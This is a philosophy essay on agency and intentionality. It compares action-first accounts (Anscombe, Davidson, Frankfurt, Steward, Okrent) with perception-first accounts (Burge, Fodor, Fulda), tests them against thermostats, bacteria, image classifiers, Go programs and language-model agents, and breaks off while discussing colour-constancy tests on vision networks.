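# Agency and Intentionality in Systems That Act: Action-Centred and Perception-Centred Accounts

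## The question and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a system that does things, as opposed to one in which things merely happen. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief may be about tomorrow's weather, and a glimpse of a dog is about the dog. Adult human beings have both agency and intentionality. Philosophers disagree about whether, and to what degree, animals, bacteria, thermostats and computer programs have either. They also disagree about which explains the other. Some hold that a creature's states come to be about the world because the creature acts in it. Others hold that a creature must first perceive or represent the world in order to act in any full sense.

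Computer science uses "agent" broadly. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig apply the word to anything that one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, the parts that let a system change something outside itself. A robot has cameras and motors, while a program receives keystrokes and file contents and acts by writing files or displaying something on a screen. Russell and Norvig call the input at any moment a percept, and they describe the agent's behaviour as a function that maps its whole history of percepts to an action. If P is the set of possible percepts, P* the set of finite sequences of them and A the set of possible actions, the agent function is f: P* → A.

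Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. At each step it registers which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Even this function's table has over a million rows (4¹⁰) for histories of exactly ten steps. The table describes only external behaviour, so many different programs could produce it. The definition does not depend on which program is running or on whether the system wants anything.

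Russell and Norvig do not claim to have found a line in nature. They call the notion a tool for analysing systems, and they point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone to understand calculators. Taken in that spirit, the definition cannot conflict with a philosophical account of agency, since it makes no claim about what the calculator is. (It has a philosophical relative in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires.)

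Problems arise when people carry conclusions from one use of the word to the other. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) observe in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that AI research sets much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. They also repeat a complaint by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues that the usual definitions rely on undefined terms, such as "perception", "action" and "goal". The complaint seems right, and the philosophical task is to define those terms. If "acting upon" only means having an effect, the definition covers nearly everything with an input, so a narrower definition has to specify what else acting requires.

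### Causing, acting, intending and being about something

Discussions of agency often conflate four notions, the weakest of which is having an effect. Acid acts on metal in this sense because it changes the metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that agency in this very broad sense is virtually everywhere, because every causal relation involves an agent and a patient.

Acting is a narrower notion. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, states the ordinary idea that an agent can make something happen and is not just a place where things happen to it. He also shows that this idea is hard to maintain if the laws of physics determine everything and are the same everywhere, because the same laws then apply inside a human body as in the air beside it and leave nothing for the person to determine. Someone who accepts this and still believes in agents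 has to find the difference between agents and other things in how their matter is organised.

A person can do something without intending to. Suppose you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar. You turned on the light intentionally, but you did not intend to alert anyone. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work of the 1950s and 1960s shaped the modern debate, took this to be a single event under two descriptions, and held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one of them. On their view, intending is more basic than acting, and a system that intends nothing performs no actions, which would rule out bacteria as agents. Others, such as Barandiaran and colleagues, credit bacteria with a "minimal agency" that rests on self-maintenance and requires no mental states.

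The last notion is aboutness, or intentionality, which is easily confused with intending to do something. Jeremy Bentham used "intentionality" to distinguish intentional actions from others, as the encyclopedia article *Intentionality* records, but the word's main sense now comes from Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). In that sense, an intention is only one example of an intentional state. Beliefs, hopes, fears and percepts are others, and one can have any of these without intending to do anything.

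The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* attributes three theses to Brentano. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that these things have what he called "intentional inexistence", a phrase whose meaning scholars still dispute. The third is that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and nothing else does. The second thesis draws attention to the odd fact that mental states can be about things that do not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, whereas Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists. Being about something is therefore not an ordinary relation, and a causal link between a system and its surroundings does not obviously supply it.

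Brentano's third thesis implies that a thermostat has a mind if one of its states really is about the temperature of the room. Most people would rather not say that a thermostat has a mind. They can reject the thesis and allow aboutness without minds, or they can say that the thermostat has only derived intentionality, the kind that a printed word has because people use it to mean something. On the second view, the state is about temperature only for the engineer who reads the dial. The same view can be applied to the sentences that a computer program prints.

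### Five systems

The cases require some terms from machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, with adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In supervised learning, a procedure adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs match the correct answers that people have attached to a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the procedure shifts the system's policy (the rule that determines what it does given what it has observed) towards actions that bring more reward. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It produces text by making such predictions one after another.

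Five systems cover most of the ground on which the accounts disagree:

- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when it falls too low and off when it rises too high.
- A bacterium senses chemicals in the fluid around it and swims towards nutrients and away from poisons.
- An image classifier is a neural network, usually a product of supervised learning, that takes in a picture and puts out a label such as "dog".
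- A Go program takes in a position on the board and puts out a move; AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, learned the game by reinforcement learning, playing against itself.
- A language model with tools, or language-model agent, runs in a loop with memory and with access to other software, so that its outputs change files, websites or other systems.

All five meet the textbook definition if displaying a label on a screen counts as acting, as Russell and Norvig allow. However, Chai and Railton (2026) report in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people call AlphaZero an agent but do not typically regard image classifiers as agents, because classifiers take no actions beyond predicting and categorising.

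Like an image classifier, a Go program selects one item from a fixed list on each turn, either one of the 361 points on the board or a pass. But its output changes the position from which it must next play, whereas the label "dog" has no effect on the next picture. This difference depends as much on what the network is connected to as on the network itself. Russell and Norvig mention a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt and has two actions, accept and reject. Such a robot could be an image classifier with an arm attached. If the robot is an agent and the classifier alone is not, then the same network can be part of an agent in one setup and not in another.

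The same issue arises with language models, where it matters more. Miehling and colleagues write that, in practice, an agent is a language model with access to tools, and that the tools determine both what it can do and what it can observe. David Poole and Alan Mackworth go further in another textbook chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, where they count an advice-giving program and the human who supplies its perceptual information as a possible single agent. We therefore have to specify a system's boundaries before we can say whether it acts.

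Suppose a language-model agent deletes the wrong file. The log will show that the system's output caused the deletion. It will not show whether the system performed an action or merely caused an effect, as acid does when it dissolves metal. It also will not show whether the system intended to delete a file, or whether any state inside it was about that file.

### Levels of agency, and what hangs on them

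One response is to distinguish levels of agency instead of seeking a single verdict. The philosopher Jeff Sebo did this at a symposium in Montreal in May 2026, where philosophers and AI researchers compared their uses of the word "agent". *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the report of the meeting, describes his three levels. Minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent can represent the world and pursue the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency, which Sebo associates most closely with adult human beings, adds reflection on one's own states and the capacity to revise beliefs and desires in light of reasons.

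*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), an earlier report that Sebo co-wrote, divided the upper end of the scale more finely. It placed a reflective level between the intentional and rational levels. An agent at the reflective level can endorse its own beliefs and desires, and an agent at the rational level can also assess them. The 2026 version includes reflection in the rational level and names the bottom of the scale.

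Sebo's levels help clarify some disagreements. Two other speakers in Montreal denied that present language models are agents, but for different reasons. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, which Sebo's middle level requires. Barandiaran argued that they do not maintain themselves as living things do, which counts against them even at the lowest level. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre granted that AI agents interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, but held that agency in the philosophical sense also requires pursuing one's own ends, and people assign these systems their goals.

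Agency may not form a ladder. Chai and Railton prefer a space with seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has a disposition to respond and almost nothing else on any dimension. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to agency. On this view, two systems can be agents to a similar extent while sharing almost no capacities. A Go program evaluates and selects moves extremely well but cannot choose which game it plays, while a bacterium keeps itself alive without planning. Those two are hard to rank on a ladder, so the seven dimensions look more useful for such comparisons. Sebo's levels are more useful for moral questions, the purpose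 he designed them for.

The most familiar moral question is who is responsible for what a system causes. If the system cannot act, blame must fall on the people who built or used it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that the capacities required for moral agency include acting, having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons, and that none of these requires consciousness.

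Moral status is a separate matter. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sebo tied a being's rights to its welfare interests, and its duties to its rational and moral agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* allows that some forms of agency could suffice for moral status even without consciousness. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* (2026) treats consciousness as necessary for moral status, and concludes that a future machine might be a moral agent with obligations even though nobody owed it anything.

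A verdict on whether a system is an agent also affects how people treat it, and one another. In Montreal, Hattiangadi worried that people would misplace their trust in machines that merely resemble agents. Alexis Morin-Martel worried instead that people might stop treating other humans as answerable, as people who can explain themselves and apologise. He argued that ordinary social life depends on this treatment, and that once programs can hold a conversation, people may begin to suspect that whoever they are dealing with is not an agent.

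### Action first or perception first

Sebo's middle level includes both representing the world and pursuing outcomes in it, but leaves open how the two are related. Some philosophers have explained representation in terms of the pursuit of outcomes, and others have done the reverse.

Mark Okrent, in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* (2010), starts from action. He argues that a response to the surroundings counts as perception only if it helps to bring about an end that the responding thing has. Responding differently to different conditions is not enough, because an iron bar does that too, and more dependably than a lion. The bar rusts whenever there is water vapour about, while a lion may or may not respond to a buffalo. The lion's responses differ from the bar's because they serve a goal. When she is hunting and the buffalo is upwind, she crouches in the grass; when she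 is asleep or has eaten, the same buffalo in the same place has no such effect. Okrent therefore says that intentionality "has teleological roots", meaning roots in goals. On this view a goal is necessary for intentionality but not sufficient, since Okrent thinks that plants and wasps act towards ends without having beliefs or desires.

Tyler Burge starts from perception. His account rests on the distinction between perceiving and merely registering a stimulus, as described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). A plate seen at an angle casts an elliptical image on the eye, but the viewer still sees it as round. Burge uses the term "constancies" for such capacities to represent a thing or property as the same even when the stimulation varies greatly. When a system has constancies, a scientific explanation of it has to include states that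 can be accurate or inaccurate. One can also assign accuracy conditions to a thermostat, but they add nothing to the explanation of how it works. For Burge, states about the world begin with perception in this sense, and perception allows an animal to represent the goals, obstacles and threats it has to deal with when it acts.

The two orders direct attention to different facts about the same system. Someone who follows Okrent will ask what a bacterium's swimming is for, while someone who follows Burge will ask whether anything in the bacterium stays constant as the stimulation changes. The image classifier is more awkward to place. It may label the same animal "dog" in sun and in shade, from the front and from the side, which at least resembles a constancy, but it is hard to name any end of its own that the label serves.

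## Accounts that start from action

People cough, blink, blush and thrash about in seizures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person "does" all these things in some minimal sense, but is usually passive throughout. Someone can also cough to warn a friend, and that cough may sound exactly like a passive one. Since the 1950s philosophers have explained in several ways what makes the warning cough an action, and each of the main explanations responds to a fault in an earlier one.

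### Anscombe: a question about reasons

Elizabeth Anscombe proposed in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a certain sense. In that sense, "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting, such as "to warn him", rather than for a cause, as in "Why did the bridge fall?" A person who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question, just as someone who answers "none" accepts the question of how much money is in their pocket. A person rejects the question by saying "I was not aware I was doing that" or "it was involuntary".

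The question "Why?" applies to an action only under a description. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man works the handle of a pump, sending poisoned water up to a house. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping, and if asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he is filling the tank. Each answer gives a wider description of the same activity, and his intention extends as far as he can go on answering. If he doesn't know about the poison, he will reject the question of why he is poisoning the household, so he is not doing that intentionally.

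Anscombe also held that a person knows what he is intentionally doing without having to observe himself, and she called this practical knowledge. Her claim seems too strong as it stands. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be succeeding, and doing so intentionally, without knowing that he is. Davidson requires only that the man know what he is doing under some description, such as "writing" or "trying to make copies".

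### Davidson: reasons as causes

A person can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. Davidson gives the example of a driver who is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and raises his arm. This tells us only that he had a reason to raise it. Perhaps he was waving to a friend. To say that he raised his arm *because* he ought to signal, we need a further link between the reason and the movement, which Davidson argues is causation.

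For Davidson, a primary reason consists of a "pro attitude" (a desire, a sense of duty or anything else that favours a kind of action) and a belief. More exactly, R is a primary reason why an agent did A under the description d only if R consists of the agent's pro attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that A, under d, has that property. Someone who pulls up weeds, for example, may want to make the lawn beautiful and believe that pulling weeds will do this. Davidson's central claim is that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

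The account also covers things that people do by mistake. Spilling my coffee is my action if I do it on purpose. It is also my action if I mean to spill tea but the cup holds coffee, because the same event is intentional under the description "spilling what is in the cup". If you jog my hand and the coffee spills, the spilling is not my action, because I do not intentionally spill anything.

However, a belief and a desire can cause the movement they favour in a way that makes it unintentional. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens. They cause him to let go, but he does not do so intentionally. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain.

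One might require the climber's want and belief to produce a further want, to loosen his hold, which then causes him to loosen it. Davidson replies that the same difficulty then arises at both steps. The want and belief might produce the further want in some freakish way, or the further want might loosen his hold by unnerving him.

The causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong suggested that the killing is intentional only if events roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned out, from trigger to bullet to wound. Davidson was unsure that this condition would exclude even the pigs case. It does not exclude the climber case, because the climber's hand opens just as a plan to let go would require.

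Davidson concluded that he could not spell out the right way for a reason to cause an action. He was also pessimistic because a complete list of conditions would amount to a law that anyone with certain beliefs and desires always acts, and he argued that no strict laws hold between states described in psychological terms. Keil defends this refusal to say more in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, but the refusal leaves the account with only necessary conditions for acting on a reason, not sufficient ones.

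### Frankfurt: guidance while the movement is under way

Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that the deviant cases are persuasive only because the agent lacks control: the climber has lost control of his grip, and nobody can steer a herd of frightened pigs. This suggests looking at what happens during the movement as well as what came before it.

Harry Frankfurt took this approach in his 1978 paper *The problem of action*. He granted that actions probably have causes, as other events do, but denied that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes something an action. In his view, whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it as it occurs.

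Frankfurt begins with purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when its course is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. If a gust pushes a cyclist sideways, the gust explains the wobble but not the correction. The adjustments need not take place. A driver coasting downhill may like the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the driver is still guiding the car if he is ready to intervene and can do so with some effect.

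A causal theorist can accept much of this. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* give the example of someone swimming the Channel whose intention keeps them swimming, and who would climb into the boat if they gave up that intention. An intention can therefore control a movement throughout. Di Nucci accepts that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms, and objects only to identifying the causes of an action with a specific belief and desire. This narrows the dispute to whether guidance has to come from an intention.

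Frankfurt's argument that it does not have to is about spiders. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. The notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

1. Some movements of a spider's body are things the spider does, and others only happen to it.
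2. Human movements divide in exactly the same way.
3. A spider neither intends anything nor deliberates.
4. So the division cannot rest on intention in a spider's case (from 1 and 3).
5. So it cannot rest on intention in a person's case either (from 2 and 4).

The argument is valid, but one can doubt the third step. A lecture in the course *Mind and Reality* asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions, citing a review of research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, sometimes losing sight of it on the way. This is at least the sort of behaviour that leads people to speak of plans. One can also doubt the second step, since human action might be a special kind of action with its own requirements.

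Nanay (2013) independently supports Frankfurt's conclusion. *Between Perception and Action* argues that beliefs and desires bring about only a small minority of actions, even in humans. Deciding to take an umbrella because one sees rain and wants to stay dry fits Davidson's pattern, but closing one's hand around the umbrella depends on something simpler, which people share with other animals.

### Steward: settling what happens

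Frankfurt's account requires the guidance to be the agent's own but does not explain what makes it so. Helen Steward offers one answer in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). She argues that an agent settles certain matters by acting. When a cat jumps down from a wall, it settles at that moment whether it will be on the ground a second later. If events before the cat's birth had already settled this, the cat would have contributed nothing of its own, and its body would only have been the place where those earlier causes took effect. Steward therefore holds that agency is a two-way power to do something or refrain from it.

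Steward attributes this power to many animals. She requires an agent to have some form of subjectivity and at least rudimentary states such as wanting and perceiving, but not to deliberate or give reasons. Her most contested claim is that settling requires earlier events and the laws of nature to leave the outcome open. On her view, if determinism is true, nothing acts. Since she thinks it is obvious that animals act, she concludes that determinism is false.

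Frankfurt had raised a difficulty for such requirements. Someone may choose to do something that another cause would have made them do if they had not chosen it. They could not have avoided the outcome, yet they seem to have acted freely. Davidson replies that the other cause would not have made them do it *intentionally*, so whether they did it intentionally still depended on them. This reply would also help Steward, because it leaves the agent something to settle.

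It does not help with determinism, but "could have refrained" can be read more weakly. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also requires alternative possibilities, but he locates them at the level at which we describe an agent and its options, not at the level of physics. An agent may then have two courses open to it even if its physical state allows only one. This reading seems preferable, if only because our reasons for thinking that cats jump do not seem to support a conclusion in fundamental physics. But it gives up the incompatibility with determinism that Steward wanted from settling, so a deterministic machine might qualify as an agent.

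### From doing to aboutness

An action can fail only relative to some standard, and John Searle's account of intention in *Intentionality* (1983) centres on this point. An intention has conditions of satisfaction, which are the conditions under which it is carried out. Searle distinguishes a prior intention, formed before the action, from an intention in action, which is present during the action itself. Someone who gets up and paces the room while thinking may not have planned to pace, but still does so intentionally. An intention in action is satisfied only if the movement occurs and that intention causes it.

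Searle illustrates this with a patient, described by William James, who has no feeling in one arm. With his eyes closed, the patient tries to raise the arm while somebody holds it down, and he is surprised when he opens his eyes and sees that it has not moved. He had an intention in action, which determined what would have counted as success, but no movement satisfied it.

The standard can be quite specific. Davidson imagines a man who wants to fly to London, England, and boards an aeroplane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. He finds the gate and takes his seat without difficulty, but he has failed because of what he wanted and believed. An observer who recorded only his movements would miss the failure.

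This suggests an argument for putting action first. A state is about something only if it can be right or wrong, or can succeed or fail. Trying to do something sets such a standard, but merely registering the surroundings does not. Nothing about Okrent's iron bar, for example, makes its rusting a success or a mistake. The states of a system that only registered its surroundings would therefore not be about anything.

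Searle would reject the last step because he gives perception its own conditions of satisfaction. The experience of seeing a yellow car, for example, is satisfied if a yellow car is there and causes the experience. Davidson's account does not support the step either. He holds that actions are caused by wants and beliefs, which are already about lawns and aeroplanes before anyone moves, so he explains action in terms of aboutness rather than the reverse.

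The argument is stronger if it starts from guidance. When a movement adjusts to interference, the adjustments tend in some direction, even where there is no intention. The argument could use the states that Nanay calls pragmatic representations. To pick up a cup, you have to represent where it is, how large it is and how heavy, or you would not know where to reach, how wide to open your hand or how hard to lift. How well such a state guides the hand depends on whether it is correct. If you take an empty carton to be full, for example, you lift it too hard. Nanay, however, counts these states as perceptual, so his view gives perception a larger role than a strict action-centred account would.

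### Three machines

The image classifier is the easiest case. We can explain why it produced the label "dog" by citing causes inside the network or the purposes of the people who built it, but neither is the classifier's reason for acting. It has no evident pro attitude towards labelling dogs correctly. It also guides nothing, since it produces its label in a single pass and doesn't adjust if something interferes. Adding an arm, as in the robot that sorts parts on a conveyor belt, would add guidance if the arm corrected its own path. But that guidance would be in the arm's controller, and the classifier would only supply the target position.

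A Go program fits these accounts better. Commentators ask why it played a move and answer "to save the corner". The program cannot answer for itself, but this does not count against it, because Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions they cannot express. The program also has rough counterparts of Davidson's two attitudes. Its estimates of which moves lead to a win resemble beliefs, and its selection of moves with high estimates resembles a preference for winning. The deviant chain has a counterpart too. If a long calculation in favour of one move overheated the processor, and the resulting fault happened to output that same move, the estimate would have caused the move, but not in the way required for the program to have played it.

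Davidson himself would have resisted the comparison. He held that we can attribute beliefs and desires only as parts of a broadly rational pattern, and argued elsewhere that having them requires language. (Computer scientists have since tried to define intention formally in ways that avoid such demands.)

The program guides its play over the whole game, though hardly in a single move. When the opponent's stones interfere with its progress towards a win, the program adjusts. The threat comes from the stones, but they do not by themselves explain the program's defence, so Frankfurt's conditions for purposive behaviour seem to hold. On Steward's view, a program settles nothing if it must play the same move whenever its starting state is the same. List's weaker reading leaves room for alternatives. What would count as refraining in a machine needs separate treatment.

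If the guidance account covers the Go program, it seems to cover the thermostat as well. When someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on to compensate. The open window explains the cold, but explaining the heating also requires mentioning the thermostat. The behaviour is therefore purposive by Frankfurt's definition, and a critic will say that an account of action that includes thermostats is mistaken.

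Frankfurt can answer this by distinguishing action from behaviour that is merely purposive. A person's pupils widen when the light fades. This movement is purposive, but the person does not perform it, because we cannot identify the person with the mechanism that guides it. Sweating is closer to what a thermostat does. A system in the body detects that it is too warm and acts to cool it, but ordinarily nobody counts sweating among the things a person actively does. If regulation of this kind is not action in a human being, it is hard to see why it should be action in a device such as a thermostat.

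The answer is persuasive about pupils and sweat, where the mechanism can be contrasted with a person, but a thermostat has no such contrast. One could say that the thermostat's guidance is its own, because the mechanism is all there is to it, or that there is nobody for the guidance to belong to. Frankfurt gives no rule for deciding between these readings, and his own example makes the second only somewhat more natural. A rule would have to say what makes a spider more than a collection of such regulators. Steward would point to the spider's wants and perceptions. Burge, who grants a primitive form of agency to creatures much simpler than spiders, looks to whether the behaviour comes from the whole organism.

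## Accounts that start from perception

Tyler Burge starts from perception to explain how states come to be about the world, but his explanation of agency starts with creatures that perceive nothing. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, swims by beating the fine hairs on its surface, and Burge counts its swimming and eating as actions. He set out this view in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and repeated much of it the next year in *Origins of Objectivity*. On his account, organisms were acting long before any of them perceived, and no state was about anything until perception arose.

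### Acting without perceiving

*Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) goes through the passages in which Burge ties action to what he calls an individual's central behavioural capacities. For Burge, an action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from these capacities and not purely from a subsystem. When a paramecium eats, the whole animal turns so that the side with the gullet faces the food. Protein also passes through its membrane, but that process does not engage the animal as a unit. Burge also excludes some useful whole-body behaviour. Shivering warms an animal and coughing clears its airway, but in his view peripheral systems normally produce both.

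If this distinction holds, it supplies the rule that Frankfurt lacked for distinguishing what a spider does from what its internal regulators do. Sweating, like shivering, would count as something an animal's regulators do. A thermostat would not count as an agent, since it is a single regulator with nothing to coordinate.

Pollon argues that Burge's distinction between action and other behaviour does not hold. For animals with a nervous system, Burge identifies central processes roughly with those that the central nervous system controls, but the brain also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing. For a paramecium, which has no nervous system, Burge says only that one can start from "analogous points". The obvious counterpart is the cell's nucleus, but it regulates almost everything in the cell through its genes, so all of the cell's behaviour would count as action. If only direct control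 counts, the nucleus controls cell division but not swimming, which depends on sensors and electrochemical gates in the cell's outer layer. No single part of the cell controls all and only the behaviour that Burge wants to call action.

Burge could reply that he offered examples and a rough guide, not a definition, and that biology may one day explain what the examples have in common. Pollon thinks this reply makes matters worse, because the account would then be correct whatever biologists discovered. He concludes that it is trivial.

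The charge seems fair, though there is nothing wrong with starting from examples. People could pick out fish long before zoologists knew what fish had in common. But zoologists later concluded that whales are not fish, and Burge does not say what finding would show that the paramecium's swimming is not agency. Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He identifies basic agency with moving towards the best overall place to be, given several, often competing, features of the surroundings, and argues that water fleas and some single-celled algae do this.

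### From sensing to perceiving

Burge's account of perception is more precise, and Pollon's charge does not apply to it. It starts from the premise that the stimulation reaching the senses does not determine what caused it. For example, an object of height h at distance d fills a visual angle θ, where tan(θ/2) = h/2d. A vase 20 centimetres tall fills about 5.7 degrees at 2 metres and about 2.9 degrees at 4 metres. If someone carries the vase from the first distance to the second, the height of its image on your retina roughly halves, but you see the vase as staying the same size.

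The angle alone does not determine an object's size, because a 20-centimetre vase at 4 metres and a 10-centimetre vase at 2 metres both fill 2.9 degrees. Your visual system has to combine the angle with an estimate of distance, which it gets from cues such as perspective and how far your eyes turn inwards. For small angles, size is roughly distance multiplied by the angle in radians. A vase that fills 0.1 radians at 2 metres and 0.05 radians at 4 metres therefore comes out at 0.2 metres both times.

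The same sum shows how perception can go wrong. If misleading cues make 4 metres look like 2, you will see a 10-centimetre vase. Your eye has registered the angle correctly, but you are mistaken about the vase's size. The Ames room, a distorted room in which one person seems to tower over another of the same height, works the same way. To explain what the viewer sees, we have to mention a size that the visual system can get right or wrong. In *Perception* (2014), Burge reserves a distinctively psychological sense of "representation" for states that have accuracy conditions by their nature, and distinguishes it from looser senses based on information, causation or function.

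The bacterium *E. coli* follows a chemical gradient by, in effect, comparing the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds earlier. While the concentration rises, it tends to keep swimming straight, and when the concentration falls, it soon tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Here too, the stimulation does not settle its cause, since a weak source nearby and a strong one farther away can produce the same rise. But nothing in the bacterium distinguishes the two cases, and it swims the same way in both. A biologist can explain its path by the concentrations at its surface, and adding that it represents food ahead would not improve the explanation.

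Suppose that the chemical is worthless to the bacterium and merely fits its receptors. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who ground representation in biological function, can say that the bacterium has made a mistake. Burge replies that accuracy and usefulness are different standards. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his example of an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. If the false alarms also made the animal stronger and more agile, they might improve its chances of survival, and each would then be both an error and a biological success. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". The predator example is not decisive, because a defender of the functional account can answer that the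 detector's function is to signal predators and that the exercise is a side effect.

Burge still connects perception to action. He says in the interview that the things animals dealt with when they merely ate, mated and navigated limit what perception could come to represent. This favours physical bodies over patterns of light on the retina, but it does not determine what a particular percept is about. For a percept to be about a particular thing, the animal must be able to discriminate that thing through perceptual constancies.

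Burge says that constancies are "certainly sufficient" for perception, and he conjectures that they are also necessary. They don't require the animal to have concepts or do calculations. The visual system conforms to a rule relating size, angle and distance without representing the rule, much as planets conform to Kepler's laws. The simplest animals in which he finds constancies are certain arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, so he thinks representational minds begin with them.

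*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out a gap in Burge's account. Burge explains how sensory states come to represent objects, but he starts with senses that already have the right connections to the surroundings. He does not try to explain how a wholly non-representational physical system first came to have states that could develop in this way. Okrent could try to fill this gap by appealing to goals, and nothing in Burge's account of constancy rules that out.

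### Fodor's paramecia and Fulda's bacteria

Jerry Fodor reached the same verdict on single cells by a different argument. He held that people behave as they do because of their mental representations, which raises the question of what else has them. If a person who avoids a bright light represents it, perhaps a paramecium that avoids the light does too, and it becomes hard to say why a paper clip represents nothing. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), Fodor distinguished creatures that have mental representations from those that don't by the kind of property they can respond to.

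Some properties, such as the intensity of light, figure in laws of nature. A law that connects light intensity to a paramecium's movements would explain those movements without mentioning representations. Being a crumpled shirt is not a property that figures in laws of nature. No sense organ detects crumpled shirts directly, so someone who notices one has to work out what it is from shapes and colours. Fodor thought that doing this requires representations.

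But the shirt's shapes and colours do figure in laws. If the person recognises the shirt by them, we could in principle explain the response by citing them alone, without mentioning the shirt. To insist that the person responds to the shirt as a shirt, we seem to need to assume that they represent it, which is what Fodor's test was supposed to establish. The test may also be too easy for machines, since one can train an image classifier to label crumpled shirts. Burge sets a different condition. Size and shape figure in laws just as light intensity does, so an insect could meet Burge's condition by perceiving them and still fail Fodor's test.

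Fermín Fulda agrees that bacteria are not cognitive agents but denies that this makes them automata. In *Natural Agency* (2017), he blames the apparent choice between the two on a "Cartesian" conception, on which agency presupposes cognition. Fulda holds that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack thinkers' open-ended responsiveness to reasons. In his conference abstract *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency* (2013), he traces the dilemma partly to the assumption that whatever pursues a goal must represent the goal and the means to it.

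Fulda instead defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, which are the opportunities and dangers that surroundings offer to a particular organism. Sugar, for example, is an affordance for a bacterium that can digest it. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, from single cells to thinkers, and requires representation only towards the upper end.

The definition removes the need to choose, but the premise "too adaptive to be a machine" is doubtful, since a Go program copes with positions that have never occurred before. Fulda could answer that these positions offer the program nothing, because it has no needs for a good move to meet. That may be right, but then the bacterium differs from the machine because it has needs, not because it is more adaptive.

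### Agency and aboutness come apart

If Burge and Fulda are right about single cells, a system can act without having any state that is about anything. A system may also be able to have such states without acting. An image classifier does not guide movement, but if it has perceptual constancies, it may represent the animals in its pictures. It would then meet part of Sebo's middle level but not his lowest level, which would be a problem for any view on which the levels build on one another.

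Okrent has to deny the second possibility, since he holds that only a thing with goals has states about the world. He could accept the results of every experiment on constancies and still say that they are not evidence about intentionality, whereas anyone who leans towards Burge would count them as evidence.

### Tests on vision networks

In the most careful recent test, *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026), a network did the same colour task that the researchers had given people in virtual reality. Each of 20 participants memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. The scene then appeared under one of five lights, and after a minute the participant looked for the same lizard among five candidates. Choosing the candidate with the same surface as the original counted as 100 per cent colour constancy, and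 choosing the one that reflected the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light counted as zero.

The network estimates the surface colour at every point of an image. The researchers trained it on computer-generated scenes, for which they knew the true surface colours, then retrained part of it on unaltered scenes from the experiment. With all the usual cues present, both the people and the network showed high colour constancy.

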